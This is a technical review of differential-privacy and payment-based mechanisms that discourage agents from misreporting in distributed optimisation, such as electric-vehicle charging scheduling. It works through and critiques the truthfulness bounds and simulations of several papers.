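Chen, Egerstedt and Wang describe how a car owner can gain by lying to an algorithm that schedules charging. Two owners pay an electricity price that rises with total demand, and the algorithm schedules both cars to keep the total cost low. Owner 1 wants to charge after midnight, so she understates the power her home will use before midnight and overstates what it will use afterwards. The algorithm then moves some of owner 2's charging to before midnight. That lowers the price when owner 1 charges, so she saves money while the total cost rises.

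*An approximately truthful mechanism for electric vehicle charging via joint differential privacy* (Han, Topcu and Pappas, 2015) uses a mediator to compute the charging schedule from users' specifications, which give the energy each car needs and its maximum charging rate in each period. Joint differential privacy keeps the scheduling process insensitive to any one user's specification, and Han and colleagues conclude that users therefore gain little by misreporting. Chen, Egerstedt and Wang credit them with a theorem that makes this link precise, in which a smaller ε gives a smaller η.

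As with the mediators, privacy limits only what a user can gain through the other users' schedules, so her own schedule must also be close to the best one for her. Whether it is depends on what she cares about. Let $r_i(t)$ be the rate at which car $i$ charges in hour $t$, and suppose the mediator minimises a convex measure of the strain that the total load puts on the grid. Let $p(t)$ be the extra strain from a little more load in hour $t$. At the best schedule,

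$$\sum_t p(t)\,r_i(t) \le \sum_t p(t)\,r(t)$$

for every schedule $r$ that meets car $i$'s specification. Otherwise the mediator could reduce the strain by moving the car slightly towards $r$. If users pay $p(t)$ for power and care only about their bills, each honest user therefore gets the cheapest schedule she could have chosen at those prices. She can gain only by changing the prices, which privacy limits.

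But suppose an owner would pay 2 dollars to have her car full by midnight, and charging that early adds 1 dollar to her bill. She can't state this preference in the specification. If she falsely says that the car is unavailable after midnight, she gets the early schedule and gains about 1 dollar. Joint privacy doesn't prevent this at any ε, because it doesn't limit how her report affects her own schedule.

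### Noise that grows with the number of rounds

*Differentially Private Distributed Constrained Optimization* (Han, Topcu and Pappas, 2014), a companion paper, has the cars do much of the computation. In each round, the server computes the gradient, which plays the role of $p(t)$, adds noise and broadcasts the result. Each car shifts its schedule away from the expensive hours and then moves to the nearest schedule that satisfies its own limits. The broadcasts satisfy standard privacy and serve as a billboard, so the schedules are jointly private by the billboard lemma. The method is meant to hide the specifications, and the paper proves nothing about truthfulness.

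A changed specification can affect a car's response in every round, and the effects accumulate. If one change of specification can move a car's adjusted schedule by at most Δ, it can change the gradient in round $k$ by up to $(k-1)L\Delta$, where $L$ measures how strongly the gradient reacts to the load. For $K$ rounds, Han and colleagues therefore use noise of scale

$$\frac{K(K-1)L\Delta}{2\varepsilon}.$$

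This is $45L\Delta/\varepsilon$ for ten rounds and $4{,}950L\Delta/\varepsilon$ for a hundred. The number of rounds must therefore be large enough to finish the schedule but small enough to limit the noise. With the best number of rounds, their bound on the excess strain shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of cars, so halving it takes 16 times as many cars.

### What the agents compute and what the cloud computes

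*Approximately Truthful Multi-Agent Optimization Using Cloud-Enforced Joint Differential Privacy* (Hale and Egerstedt, 2015) treats a more general problem. Each agent $i$ has a state $x_i$ in a permitted set $X_i$ and a cost $f_i(x_i)$ that depends only on its own state. Both the cost function and the set are private. The agents affect one another through shared constraints $g(x) \le 0$, such as a limit on total power or on the distance between robots. The aim is to minimise the total cost within these constraints.

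The server, a trusted cloud computer, keeps a vector $\mu$ with one price for each constraint. In optimisation, the states are called *primal* variables and the prices *dual* variables. In round $k$:

1. Each agent sends its state to the cloud.
2. The cloud works out how each agent's state affects the constraints, which is the derivative $g_{x_i}$, and adds Laplace noise $w_i$.
3. It multiplies the result by the prices and sends agent $i$ the message
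$$\tilde q_i(k) = \big(g_{x_i}(x(k)) + w_i(k)\big)^{\top}\mu(k).$$
4. Each agent updates its own state:
$$x_i(k+1) = \Pi_{X_i}\big[x_i(k) - \gamma_k\big(\nabla f_i(x_i(k)) + \tilde q_i(k) + \alpha_k x_i(k)\big)\big].$$
5. Meanwhile, the cloud updates the prices, with separate Laplace noise $w_g$ on the constraint values:
$$\mu(k+1) = \Pi_M\big[\mu(k) + \gamma_k\big(g(x(k)) + w_g(k) - \alpha_k\mu(k)\big)\big].$$

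Here $\Pi$ moves any result outside the permitted set to the nearest point inside it, and $M$ is a bounded set known to contain the right prices. The step size $\gamma_k$ shrinks over time, as does $\alpha_k$, which keeps the process stable. Because the noise has mean zero and the steps shrink at suitable rates, the states and prices converge to an exact solution when everyone is honest.

*Cloud-Enabled Differentially Private Multi-Agent Optimization with Constraints* (2015), an earlier paper by the same authors, developed this system to protect private data. It notes that a household's power readings can reveal its daily schedule. Encryption can protect the readings on their way to the cloud, but the agents have to decrypt the cloud's replies to use them, and exact replies could expose other agents' states.

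Suppose two households share a line that can carry 10 kW. Each would like to draw 8 kW, and drawing $x$ kW causes it an inconvenience of $\frac12(x-8)^2$. With honest reports, the price settles at 3, and each household draws 5 kW and has an inconvenience of 4.5. If the second household always reports 2 kW less than it draws, the price settles at 2. Both then draw 6 kW, and the liar's inconvenience falls to 2. The reports to the cloud add up to 10 kW, but the line is carrying 12 kW.

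Hale and Egerstedt assume that agents want the shared constraints to hold and follow the cloud's messages, even when they lie about their states. They expect a liar to shift its share of the burden onto the other agents, who compensate for the lie. In this example nobody compensates. The other household gains as much as the liar, and the line is overloaded.

### A limit on the whole trajectory

An agent's private data is its *trajectory*, the full sequence of its states. Hale and Egerstedt call two sets of trajectories adjacent if they differ only for one agent, and if that agent's trajectories differ by at most $B$ in total:

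$$\sum_k \|x_i(k) - \tilde x_i(k)\|_1 \le B.$$

The 1-norm $\|\cdot\|_1$ sums the absolute differences across all coordinates. The privacy inequality must hold only for adjacent trajectories, whereas the joint definition used so far covers any two reports.

The limit allows the noise to keep a fixed scale for as long as the system runs. For the prices, the scale is $K_gB/\varepsilon$, where $K_g$ is the most that the constraint values can change per unit change in a state. A false report that is off by $d$ in one round then uses up at most $\varepsilon d/B$ of the privacy budget. The errors over all rounds add up to at most $B$, so they use up at most $\varepsilon$ in total, however many rounds there are. Without the limit, a small constant error would eventually use up any budget. With $B = 3$, an agent that is off by 0.1 in every round reaches the limit after 30 rounds, and if it continued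 for 3,000 rounds, the privacy parameter would be $100\varepsilon$.

That calculation may explain a disagreement in the literature. Hale and Egerstedt present the infinite horizon as an advantage of trajectory-level privacy, while Chen, Egerstedt and Wang write that the truthfulness guarantees of earlier server-based methods weaken as the number of rounds grows. Both can be right, because the privacy parameter stays at ε forever if the lie's total size is limited but grows without bound if the lie continues at the same size.

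Chen, Egerstedt and Wang also write that these methods need an aggregator that can verify what agents report. Hale and Egerstedt's system does not meet this requirement, because only agent $i$ knows $f_i$ and $X_i$, so nobody else can tell what its next state should be.

The proof of joint privacy has a gap. Hale and Egerstedt choose each source of noise so that the quantity it protects has parameter ε, and then treat all the messages together as post-processing with the same ε. But under composition, the parameters of separate private quantities add up. With $N$ agents, the messages to the other agents depend on $N-1$ noisy derivatives as well as the noisy constraint values, so the guarantee could be as weak as $N\varepsilon$. The loss is smaller if an agent shares constraints with only a few others. Adding more noise would restore the intended ε.

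### Lies that fade and lies that last

Hale and Egerstedt justify the limit $B$ by assuming that agents are opportunistic but not malicious, so a false trajectory stays related to the true one and does not stop the algorithm from converging. The household that always reports 2 kW too little fits this assumption, but with $B = 3$ it exceeds the limit in the second round.

Noise does not help against such a lie in the long run. To the cloud, a household that reports 2 kW too little on a 10 kW line looks exactly like an honest household on a 12 kW line. The algorithm therefore converges to 6 kW for each household despite the noise, and the lying household gains 2.5 whatever the value of ε.

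If a lie stays within the limit, its errors add up to at most $B$ over an infinite run and must therefore shrink towards zero. The algorithm's steps shrink too, so the effect of these errors fades and the algorithm still converges to the honest solution. This would happen without noise as well.

Privacy can therefore affect the incentive to lie only before the algorithm settles. That period can matter because, in the applications Hale and Egerstedt have in mind, each state is a physical quantity at a point in time, and an agent bears its cost as the algorithm runs. A robot that avoids a long detour for the first hour benefits even if it ends up in the same place.

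### A bound that holds without privacy

Hale and Egerstedt's main result, their Theorem 3, is meant to limit the gain from lying at every time $k$. It uses two constants:

- $\lambda_i$ is an upper limit on agent $i$'s cost anywhere in its permitted set.
- $\rho_i$ is an upper limit on how much that cost can differ between any two permitted states. It is the smaller of $2\lambda_i$ and $K_iD_i$, where $K_i$ is the steepest slope of the cost and $D_i$ is the width of the set.

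The theorem states that, for a lie within the limit $B$ and for ε below 1,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{truth}}[f_i] \le \mathbb{E}_{\text{lie}}[f_i] + \beta, \qquad \beta = 2\max_i\rho_i + \varepsilon\lambda_i.$$

The proof replaces the trajectories in three steps. It first replaces agent $i$'s trajectory while holding the others fixed, which adds at most $\rho_i$. It then replaces the other agents' trajectories. Joint privacy limits the effect of this step to a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, which adds at most $2\varepsilon\lambda_i$. Finally, it replaces agent $i$'s trajectory again, which adds another $\rho_i$.

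But Hale and Egerstedt had already proved, in their Lemma 8, that agent $i$'s cost can never differ by more than $\rho_i$ between two permitted states. Averages cannot differ by more than that either, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{truth}}[f_i] \le \mathbb{E}_{\text{lie}}[f_i] + \rho_i$$

with no noise and for any lie. Since β is at least twice $\rho_i$, the theorem would hold if the cloud published every state exactly. It also holds for lies far beyond $B$. The proof yields $2\varepsilon\lambda_i$ where the theorem states $\varepsilon\lambda_i$, but this slip does not make the theorem false, because the terms in ρ are already more than enough.

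Hale and Egerstedt call the ρ term a feature of the problem and recommend using ε to counteract the influence of false information. Only the term in ε concerns influence through other agents. But as ε goes to 0, β falls only to $2\max_i\rho_i$, which is at least twice the most that an agent could gain under any circumstances.

Theorem 3 lacks the best-response condition that removes the agent's own output from the comparison in the theorem on mediators. An agent that cared only about $f_i$ would ignore the cloud and go to its favourite state, so the state it reaches by following the messages is generally not its best response.

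If agents refuse to violate the constraints, each agent's state at the exact solution is a best response, meaning that it has the lowest cost among the states that keep $g(x) \le 0$ given the other agents' states. When one household draws 5 kW from the 10 kW line, for instance, the other can draw at most 5 kW. But the proof of Theorem 3 does not use this property, and the theorem covers every round, including early ones in which the states may be far from the solution.

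### What the same noise could guarantee

The noise does support a useful bound, by way of standard privacy. The cloud adds noise to everything it sends, including agent $i$'s own message. An agent that follows the update rule computes its real state from those messages and its own private data, so the exact limit from standard privacy applies. If the cost can vary by at most $R$, a lie within $B$ gains at most

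$$R\tanh(\varepsilon_{\text{total}}/2),$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{total}}$ is the sum of the parameters for all the noisy quantities that the agent's report affects. With $N$ agents, this is at most $(N+1)\varepsilon$. Unlike β, the limit is never more than $R$, and it goes to 0 with ε.

The results remain useful under standard privacy here, unlike in the example of the driver with ten destinations, because the agent's objective stays on its own computer. The messages carry only information about the shared constraints, and the agent adapts its state to its own needs. But as with the unlocked chargers, an agent loses almost nothing by lying.

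### Eight agents and 250,000 rounds

Hale and Egerstedt tested their algorithm on eight agents in a square whose coordinates run from −10 to 10. Each agent's cost is half the squared distance to its own target. Four constraints keep certain agents near one another. One requires the squared distances from agent 4 to agents 5 and 6 to add up to at most 3.

The experiment used $B = 3$ and ε = ln 3, or about 1.10, and ran the algorithm for 250,000 rounds. The noise on the constraint values had a scale of about 328, far larger than the limits of 3 and 5. When everyone was honest, the states still ended 0.54 away from the exact solution and the prices 0.69 away, because the shrinking steps had averaged out most of the noise.

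In a second run, agent 6 lied by reporting its target, the corner (10, 10), as its position in every round, regardless of where it was. Hale and Egerstedt found that its gain stayed below 0.1β throughout. They take this as a sign that β may be loose, since it rests on worst-case constants.

It is so loose that the result shows very little. Agent 6's cost has a maximum slope of 20, and the square has a width of 40 in the 1-norm, so ρ is 20 × 40 = 800.

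| Quantity for agent 6 | Value |
|---|---|
| Cost at the exact solution when everyone is honest | about 100 |
| Highest cost anywhere in the square | 400 |
| ρ, the limit without privacy | 800 |
| β as the theorem states it | at least 2,480 |
| β as the proof derives it | at least 3,360 |

Costs cannot be negative, so once the honest run has settled, agent 6 could gain at most about 100 by lying. A tenth of β is at least 248, so even a lie that moved the agent to its target at no cost would pass the test.

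The simulation also departs from the theorem's conditions in two ways. The first, a minor one, is that the theorem requires ε to be below 1, and ln 3 is slightly above that. The proof uses this condition only to bound $e^{\varepsilon}$ by $1 + 2\varepsilon$, and the bound still holds at ln 3, where the two sides are 3 and about 3.2.

The second problem is serious. At the honest solution, agent 6 is near (3, −2), about 19 units in the 1-norm from its reported position. The difference in a single late round is therefore about six times the total limit of 3. To stay within that limit for 250,000 rounds, the agent could be off by only 0.000012 per round on average. Hale and Egerstedt call the two runs adjacent, but the lie they simulated appears to exceed the limit by millions of units, so their privacy guarantee does not cover it.

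For lies that do stay within $B$, standard privacy gives a bound that can be calculated for this network. Agent 6's reports affect the constraint values, its own message and the messages to agents 4 and 7. With the noise that Hale and Egerstedt used, the privacy parameters for these add up to 2.5ε, of which 1.5ε is for the other agents' messages. Since the cost varies by at most 400, such a lie gains at most $400\tanh(1.25\varepsilon)$. At ε = ln 3 this is about 350, still a weak limit. At ε = 0.1 it is about 50, compared with at least 1,680 for β, but the noise would have to be 11 times as large as at ε = ln 3.

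Both runs that Hale and Egerstedt report include the noise. Showing whether the noise reduced agent 6's gain would require a comparison with the same lie in a system without noise.

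## Distributed optimisation with no central server

In Hale and Egerstedt's system, a cloud computer sees every agent's state and adds the noise. Some networks have no such computer, and each agent exchanges messages only with a few neighbours. Chen, Egerstedt and Wang designed their 2025 algorithm for this case and describe it as the first to ensure truthfulness without a central aggregator.

The algorithm solves *aggregative optimisation* problems, in which each agent's cost depends on its own decision and on an average over all agents. With $m$ agents, the aim is to minimise

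$$\sum_{i=1}^m f_i(x_i, \phi(x)), \qquad \phi(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m g_i(x_i).$$

Here $x_i$ is agent $i$'s decision, which must lie in a permitted set $X_i$, and $g_i(x_i)$ is its contribution to the average. Only agent $i$ knows $f_i$, $g_i$ and $X_i$.

Suppose 1,000 car owners each choose what share $x_i$ of their charging to do in the evening, and the price of evening power equals the average share $\phi$. An owner whose favourite share is $t_i$ has a cost of $x_i\phi + \frac12(x_i - t_i)^2$, which is her bill plus her inconvenience. If every owner's favourite share is 0.6, the total cost is lowest when each does 20% of her charging in the evening.

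An owner who charges more in the evening changes her own cost directly and also slightly raises the average $\phi$, which raises everybody's bill. To account for both effects, each agent needs two averages that it cannot see: $\phi$ and the average *sensitivity*, which is how much the agents' costs rise, on average, when $\phi$ rises a little. In the example, owner $j$'s sensitivity is her share $x_j$, so the average sensitivity also equals $\phi$.

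### Averaging among neighbours

Agents can estimate an average by repeatedly mixing their own numbers with their neighbours'. Suppose four owners in a ring hold the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 8, and each replaces her number with half of it plus a quarter of each neighbour's. After one round they hold 4, 4, 6 and 6, after two rounds 4.5, 4.5, 5.5 and 5.5, and the numbers keep approaching the average of 5. The sum stays at 20 throughout. If an owner's original number later changes, she adds the change to her estimate, so the estimates still add up to the correct total.

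This method does not work well when the messages are noisy. Each noisy message shifts the sum, and the errors build up because later steps don't correct them. When Chen, Egerstedt and Wang added noise to an existing algorithm of this kind, it diverged.

### The algorithm line by line

Their own algorithm gives each agent three quantities to keep: its decision $x_i$, an estimate $\psi_i$ of the average $\phi$, and a running total $y_i$ from which it works out the average sensitivity. At the start, $\psi_i$ is the agent's own contribution $g_i(x_i)$ and $y_i$ is its own sensitivity. Write $\nabla_1 f_i$ and $\nabla_2 f_i$ for the derivatives of its cost with respect to its decision and the average, and $w_{ij}$ for the weight it gives to neighbour $j$. In round $t$:

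1. Agent $i$ receives its neighbours' noisy totals $\tilde y_j$ and cuts back any that are too large to be genuine.
2. It mixes them with its own total and adds its current sensitivity, multiplied by a weight $\gamma_t$:
$$y_i(t+1) = y_i(t) + \sum_j w_{ij}\big(\tilde y_j(t) - y_i(t)\big) + \gamma_t\nabla_2 f_i(x_i(t), \psi_i(t)).$$
3. It changes its decision to reduce the estimated total cost, with a step of size $\lambda_t$, and moves to the nearest permitted point:
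$$x_i(t+1) = \Pi_{X_i}\Big[x_i(t) - \lambda_t\Big(\nabla_1 f_i + \nabla g_i\,\frac{y_i(t+1)-y_i(t)}{\gamma_t}\Big)\Big].$$
4. It receives its neighbours' noisy estimates $\tilde\psi_j$ of the average.
5. It updates its own estimate:
$$\psi_i(t+1) = g_i(x_i(t+1)) + (1-\alpha_t)\big(\psi_i(t) - g_i(x_i(t))\big) + \omega_t\sum_j w_{ij}\big(\tilde\psi_j(t) - \psi_i(t)\big).$$
6. It adds fresh Laplace noise to $y_i$ and $\psi_i$ and sends both to its neighbours.

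Noise affects the two tracked quantities differently. The decision uses only the latest increase in $y_i$. Averaged over all agents, that increase contains the noise of one round instead of every round so far.

The estimate $\psi_i$ has no such protection, so the algorithm uses two decaying weights to update it. The difference $\psi_i - g_i(x_i)$ is what the agent has learned from others, and the weight $\alpha_t$ shrinks it slightly, along with the old noise it contains. The weight $\omega_t$ gives new messages less influence in later rounds.

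The step $\lambda_t$ and the weights $\gamma_t$, $\omega_t$ and $\alpha_t$ all fall as powers of the round number $t$. For example, $\lambda_t$ is proportional to $(t+1)^{-u}$, so a larger $u$ makes the steps shrink faster. The noise also shrinks, but more slowly than $1/t$.

### How the total ε stays finite

Each round's privacy loss is the largest change a false report can make to that round's messages, divided by the scale of the noise. A false report can replace an agent's entire cost function, contribution and permitted set, but Hale and Egerstedt's guarantee covers only lies of limited total size.

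An agent adds at most a multiple of $\gamma_t$ to its running total in each round, and mixing spreads its older additions over the network. A lie can therefore change the message about $y_i$ by an amount of order $\gamma_t$. It can change the message about $\psi_i$ by an amount of order $\lambda_t/(\gamma_t\omega_t)$, because an agent has little new information to send its neighbours once its decision has almost stopped changing.

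Let $a$ and $b$ be the exponents of $\gamma_t$ and $\omega_t$, and let $s_y$ and $s_\psi$ be those of the two kinds of noise. Chen, Egerstedt and Wang show that the total privacy parameter is then at most

$$\varepsilon = \sum_t\left(\frac{C_1}{(t+1)^{u-a-b-s_\psi}} + \frac{C_2}{(t+1)^{a-s_y}}\right),$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants. A sum of this form is finite over infinitely many rounds exactly when both exponents are above 1, so the steps and weights have to shrink sufficiently faster than the noise. The noisy messages then serve as a billboard, so the decisions are jointly private with the same ε.

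The proof wrongly assumes that the first messages are the same whatever an agent reports, because $\psi_i$ starts at $g_i(x_i)$, and $g_i$ is part of the report. Accounting for this difference adds a finite amount to ε, because mixing soon spreads the difference over the network.

A finite total can still be very large. In the settings that Chen, Egerstedt and Wang simulate for truthfulness, the second exponent is 1.01, just above the limit. The second part of their formula is then about 118 after 4,000 rounds and about 1,560 over an infinite run. At ε = 118, the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ has 52 digits, which is too large to limit anything in practice. Reducing this part to 1 over an infinite run would take about 1,560 times as much noise in the messages about $y_i$.

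### A truthfulness bound that ε barely affects

The main result, Theorem 2, states that no agent can lower its expected cost by more than

$$\eta = (L_{f,1} + L_{f,2}L_g)\,D + 2\varepsilon D_f$$

by running the algorithm with false data. $L_{f,1}$ and $L_{f,2}$ are the steepest slopes of an agent's cost in its own decision and in the average, $L_g$ is the steepest slope of its contribution, $D$ is the width of the set of all permitted decisions, and $D_f$ is the largest size of any agent's cost. The proof assumes that ε is below 1.

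The slope limits alone show how much an agent's cost can vary. For any two sets of decisions $x$ and $x'$,

$$|f_i(x_i,\phi(x)) - f_i(x_i',\phi(x'))| \le L_{f,1}\|x_i - x_i'\| + L_{f,2}\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|.$$

The first distance is at most $D$. The average moves by at most $L_g$ times the distance between $x$ and $x'$, so the second distance is at most $L_gD$. The right-hand side is therefore at most $(L_{f,1}+L_{f,2}L_g)D$, which is the first term of η.

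The first term of the bound already covers any change in cost between any two outcomes, so the bound would hold even without noise, for any lie and any number of liars. Hale and Egerstedt's bound had the same defect. Privacy affects only the second term, and that term makes the bound looser.

For the car owners with a favourite share of 0.6, the slopes are 1.4, 1 and 1. One owner's permitted set is 1 wide, and the combined set for all 1,000 owners is $\sqrt{1{,}000}$, or about 31.6, wide. The first term is about 76, although an owner's cost can vary by at most 1.08. Reducing ε from 1 to 0.01 only lowers η from 78 to 76. Adding owners makes the bound worse because the width of the combined set grows with $\sqrt m$.

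Chen, Egerstedt and Wang call the first term "intrinsic" because it is the effect of an agent's changed decision on its own cost. A sharper proof could make it smaller, but joint privacy alone could not remove it. At the best solution, the price is 0.2 and each owner charges 20% in the evening, at a cost of 0.12. At that price, an owner who cared only about her own cost would choose 40%. She can get 40%, and lower her cost to 0.10, by claiming that her favourite share is 0.8.

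Her lie raises the price by less than 0.0001, so the other 999 owners hardly notice it, and she would gain just as much from it in a network of a million. The algorithm does not give each owner her best response, because it requires her to hold back for the sake of the others.

### Exact convergence or finite ε

Theorem 1 of the same paper guarantees that the algorithm converges to an exact solution despite the noise, at least when the total cost is convex. But its conditions contradict those of Theorem 2:

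| What shrinks | Exponent for exact convergence | Exponent for truthfulness | Simulated for accuracy | Simulated for truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step size $\lambda_t$ | below 1 | above 2 | 0.51 | 3.1 |
| Weight on new sensitivities $\gamma_t$ | below 1 | above 1 | 0.01 | 1.2 |
| Weight on neighbours' estimates $\omega_t$ | below 1 | below 1 | 0.01 | 0.4 |
| Forgetting $\alpha_t$ | below 1 | above 1 | 0.53 | 2 |

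With an exponent below 1, the steps add up to infinity, so the algorithm can move as far as it needs to. With steps of $(t+1)^{-3.1}$, the total never exceeds about 1.18, however long the algorithm runs. The first step accounts for 1 of that total, and the steps after the tenth add up to 0.003.

Suppose all 1,000 owners start with no evening charging and know both averages exactly. With these steps, they reach a share of 0.41 and stay there, although the best share is 0.2. A different first step might land closer, but the later steps are too small to correct a bad first step.

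Better step sizes would not resolve the conflict. The owner's lie about her favourite share changes everybody else's exact solution by about 0.0001. If an algorithm converges exactly, the others' decisions settle on one set of values if she tells the truth and a slightly different set if she lies. Anyone who sees those values can tell which report she made, so the algorithm cannot be differentially private for any finite ε.

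*Local Differential Privacy for Distributed Stochastic Aggregative Optimization with Guaranteed Optimality* (Chen and Wang, 2025) achieves both exact convergence and a finite total ε for aggregative problems by protecting only individual data points. Each agent receives a stream of data, and the guarantee hides a change to one data point in each of the agent's datasets. A single data point has no effect on the long-run solution, so exact convergence does not reveal it. The guarantee does not cover an agent that lies about its whole cost function, because such a lie changes all of the agent's data.

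Chen, Egerstedt and Wang acknowledge that truthfulness costs accuracy. Their Theorem 3 states that, under the truthful settings, the algorithm ends within some distance of the solution. For strongly convex costs, which curve upwards at least as fast as some parabola, the squared distance is at most of order

$$\text{constant} + \frac{1}{\eta^2}.$$

In the proof, the constant includes the squared distance from the starting point to the solution, so the theorem does not guarantee that the algorithm ends any closer to the solution than it began. The second term is also doubtful, because it comes from treating η as proportional to ε, but η never falls below its large first term. Since the noise scale grows as $1/\varepsilon$, the term should be $1/\varepsilon^2$.

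### 100,000 vehicles

The paper tests the algorithm on a simulated night of charging for 100,000 electric vehicles, 10,000 from each of ten models. Each vehicle exchanges messages with four others chosen at random. With the settings for exact convergence, the algorithm filled the overnight dip in demand and converged only slightly more slowly than an existing noise-free algorithm. With the settings for truthful reporting, the total cost stayed higher.

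Chen, Egerstedt and Wang tested the effect of lying by having all the owners of one car model misreport their household demand, as owner 1 did in the paper's two-car example. They ran the test for three different models. After 4,000 rounds, the liars saved less under the new algorithm than under the existing noise-free one, and their lies raised the total cost by less. The paper does not report ε or η for these runs, or whether they used the accurate or the truthful settings.

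The missing detail matters. With the accurate settings, the algorithm approaches the same schedule as it would without noise, so a lie would eventually gain just as much. Theorem 2's guarantee would also not apply, because the noise shrinks faster than the influence it is meant to hide. With the truthful settings, the schedule almost stops changing after a few rounds, so even without noise it would respond little to any report, true or false.

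The theorem also covers only a single liar, whereas 10,000 owners lied together here, which multiplies the privacy parameter by 10,000. The definition of η-truthfulness assumes that liars accept the schedules their false reports produce, but Chen, Egerstedt and Wang let them charge in the hours when the predicted price was below what it would have been under honest reporting. The result shows that the algorithm can reduce the effect of a large coordinated lie under some settings, but it does not test the theorem.

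### Charging agents for the harm they cause

Payments can supply the missing best response. Under VCG, agent $i$ pays

$$p_i = \sum_{j\neq i} f_j(x^*) - \min_x\sum_{j\neq i} f_j(x),$$

where $x^*$ is the solution for the reported costs and the $f_j$ are the others' reported costs. An agent's cost plus its payment is then lowest when the total cost is lowest.

The owner with a favourite share of 0.6 pays about 0.04 if she is honest and 0.08 if she claims 0.8. Lying now raises her total from 0.16 to 0.18, whereas without the payment it lowered her total from 0.12 to 0.10. The 0.02 she loses by lying does not shrink as the network grows.

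Chen, Egerstedt and Wang object that existing versions of VCG do not handle costs that depend on an average, need a central aggregator, and have payments that do not add up to zero. In the example, the owners would pay about 40 in total, on top of a total cost of 120. In a large network, though, the operator could return this money in equal shares, since one owner's report would barely change her share.

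In *Harnessing Individual Motivation for Collective Efficiency*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) design payments for problems in which agents affect one another through both their costs and shared constraints, such as suppliers who use the same roads to meet a common demand. They propose a VCG payment and a *shadow price*, a per-unit charge similar to a road toll. They show that under either scheme, participants' own best choices coincide with the jointly optimal solution. In their experiments, neither scheme was always better for participants. Both schemes still assume a coordinating administrator.

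Zhong and Angeli (2025), in *A Truthful Mechanism Design for Distributed Optimisation Algorithms in Networks*, keep a central unit but give it a smaller role. The agents solve the problem $N+1$ times among themselves, once with all $N$ agents and once without each of them in turn. The central unit takes the median of the agents' answers as the outcome, asks each agent what the outcomes would cost it, and computes the VCG payments. If the agents' costs are strongly convex and each agent sticks to one cost function throughout, honesty is a dominant strategy up to an error that vanishes as the number of rounds grows.

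Running the problem $N+1$ times gives agents a new way to cheat. In the run without agent 1, agent 2 can pretend that its cost is extremely low. Agent 1 then appears to have done agent 2 enormous harm and receives a huge bill. Zhong and Angeli prove that, if agents may do this, the only stable outcomes in pure strategies have one agent taking part and deciding alone while everyone else stays out.

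The remedy is a filter. Agents send the central unit their states and gradients from every run, and the unit checks whether a single convex cost function could have produced them all. An agent whose data fail the check pays a penalty of more than 1, which is larger than the error in the guarantee because that error is below 1. Agents can still raise one another's bills by limited amounts, but taking part costs an agent at most a negligible amount more than staying out.

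The guarantee depends on two restrictive assumptions, that agents avoid anything that might trigger the filter and that they choose their lies before the algorithm starts. Zhong and Angeli leave lies that adapt to the neighbours' behaviour to future work. They tested the mechanism on four electric vehicles, and each owner did best with her true parameter. For 100,000 vehicles, the mechanism would need 100,001 runs. It also gives the central unit a detailed record of everybody's costs, which joint privacy does not require.

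### Payments between neighbours

*Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents* (Chen and Wang, 2026) studies agents who train a shared statistical model without a central unit. In each round, every agent mixes its model parameters with its neighbours' and then takes a step that reduces the error on its own data. The direction and size of that step come from a *gradient*, which the agent estimates from a sample of its data.

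An agent can pull the final model towards its own data by exaggerating its gradients. Suppose five agents estimate the average of their local means. If one agent doubles its gradients, the result moves a sixth of the way from the true average towards that agent's mean. That agent's squared error falls by 31%, but the average squared error across all five rises.

The payment rule needs only numbers that neighbours already share. Let $\theta_i(t)$ be agent $i$'s parameters in round $t$. Each pair of neighbours computes

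$$\Delta_i = \|\theta_i(t+1) - 2\theta_i(t) + \theta_i(t-1)\|^2$$

for both agents, which measures how abruptly each one's movement has changed. The agent with the larger value pays the other the difference, multiplied by a coefficient $C_t$. Both can check the sum, and the payments always add up to zero across the network. Exaggerated or noisy gradients make an agent's movement more abrupt, so it pays more.

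Chen and Wang prove that, with a suitable growing coefficient, the size of any manipulation worth its cost shrinks to zero. The model therefore converges to the exact solution even if agents manipulate their gradients when they gain from doing so. An agent's total gain over infinitely many rounds stays below a finite limit if the others are truthful. The designer can make this limit as small as desired, but this requires larger payments. Unlike η in the 2025 paper, the limit has no fixed term that is already at least as large as any possible gain.

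The guarantee covers fewer kinds of lies. It allows for an agent multiplying its gradients by a factor of at least 1 and adding noise that averages to zero, but not for an agent inventing a different cost function. Chen and Wang argue that other manipulations offer no clear advantage. They also exclude malicious agents, who could collect payments by always using very small gradients.

The rule was tested with five agents in a ring, two of whom manipulated their gradients. The tasks were recognising handwritten characters and predicting the next letter in Shakespeare's plays. Without payments, the two agents gained more by manipulating more strongly. With payments and a large enough coefficient, honesty was their best choice. Testing two manipulators goes slightly beyond the theorem, which considers one at a time.

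Chen and Wang criticise joint privacy for sacrificing accuracy to ensure truthfulness, and cite the 2025 algorithm as their example. But in their comparison table, they list a finite limit on the gain from lying for both that algorithm and the payment rule. Any bounded cost keeps this gain finite, even without privacy or payments.

The payment rule can also be expensive for honest agents. An agent with noisier data than its neighbours moves more abruptly even if it never lies, so it has to pay those neighbours. Chen and Wang prove that the expected payment in each round shrinks to zero, but it can shrink so slowly that the honest agent's total payments grow without limit.
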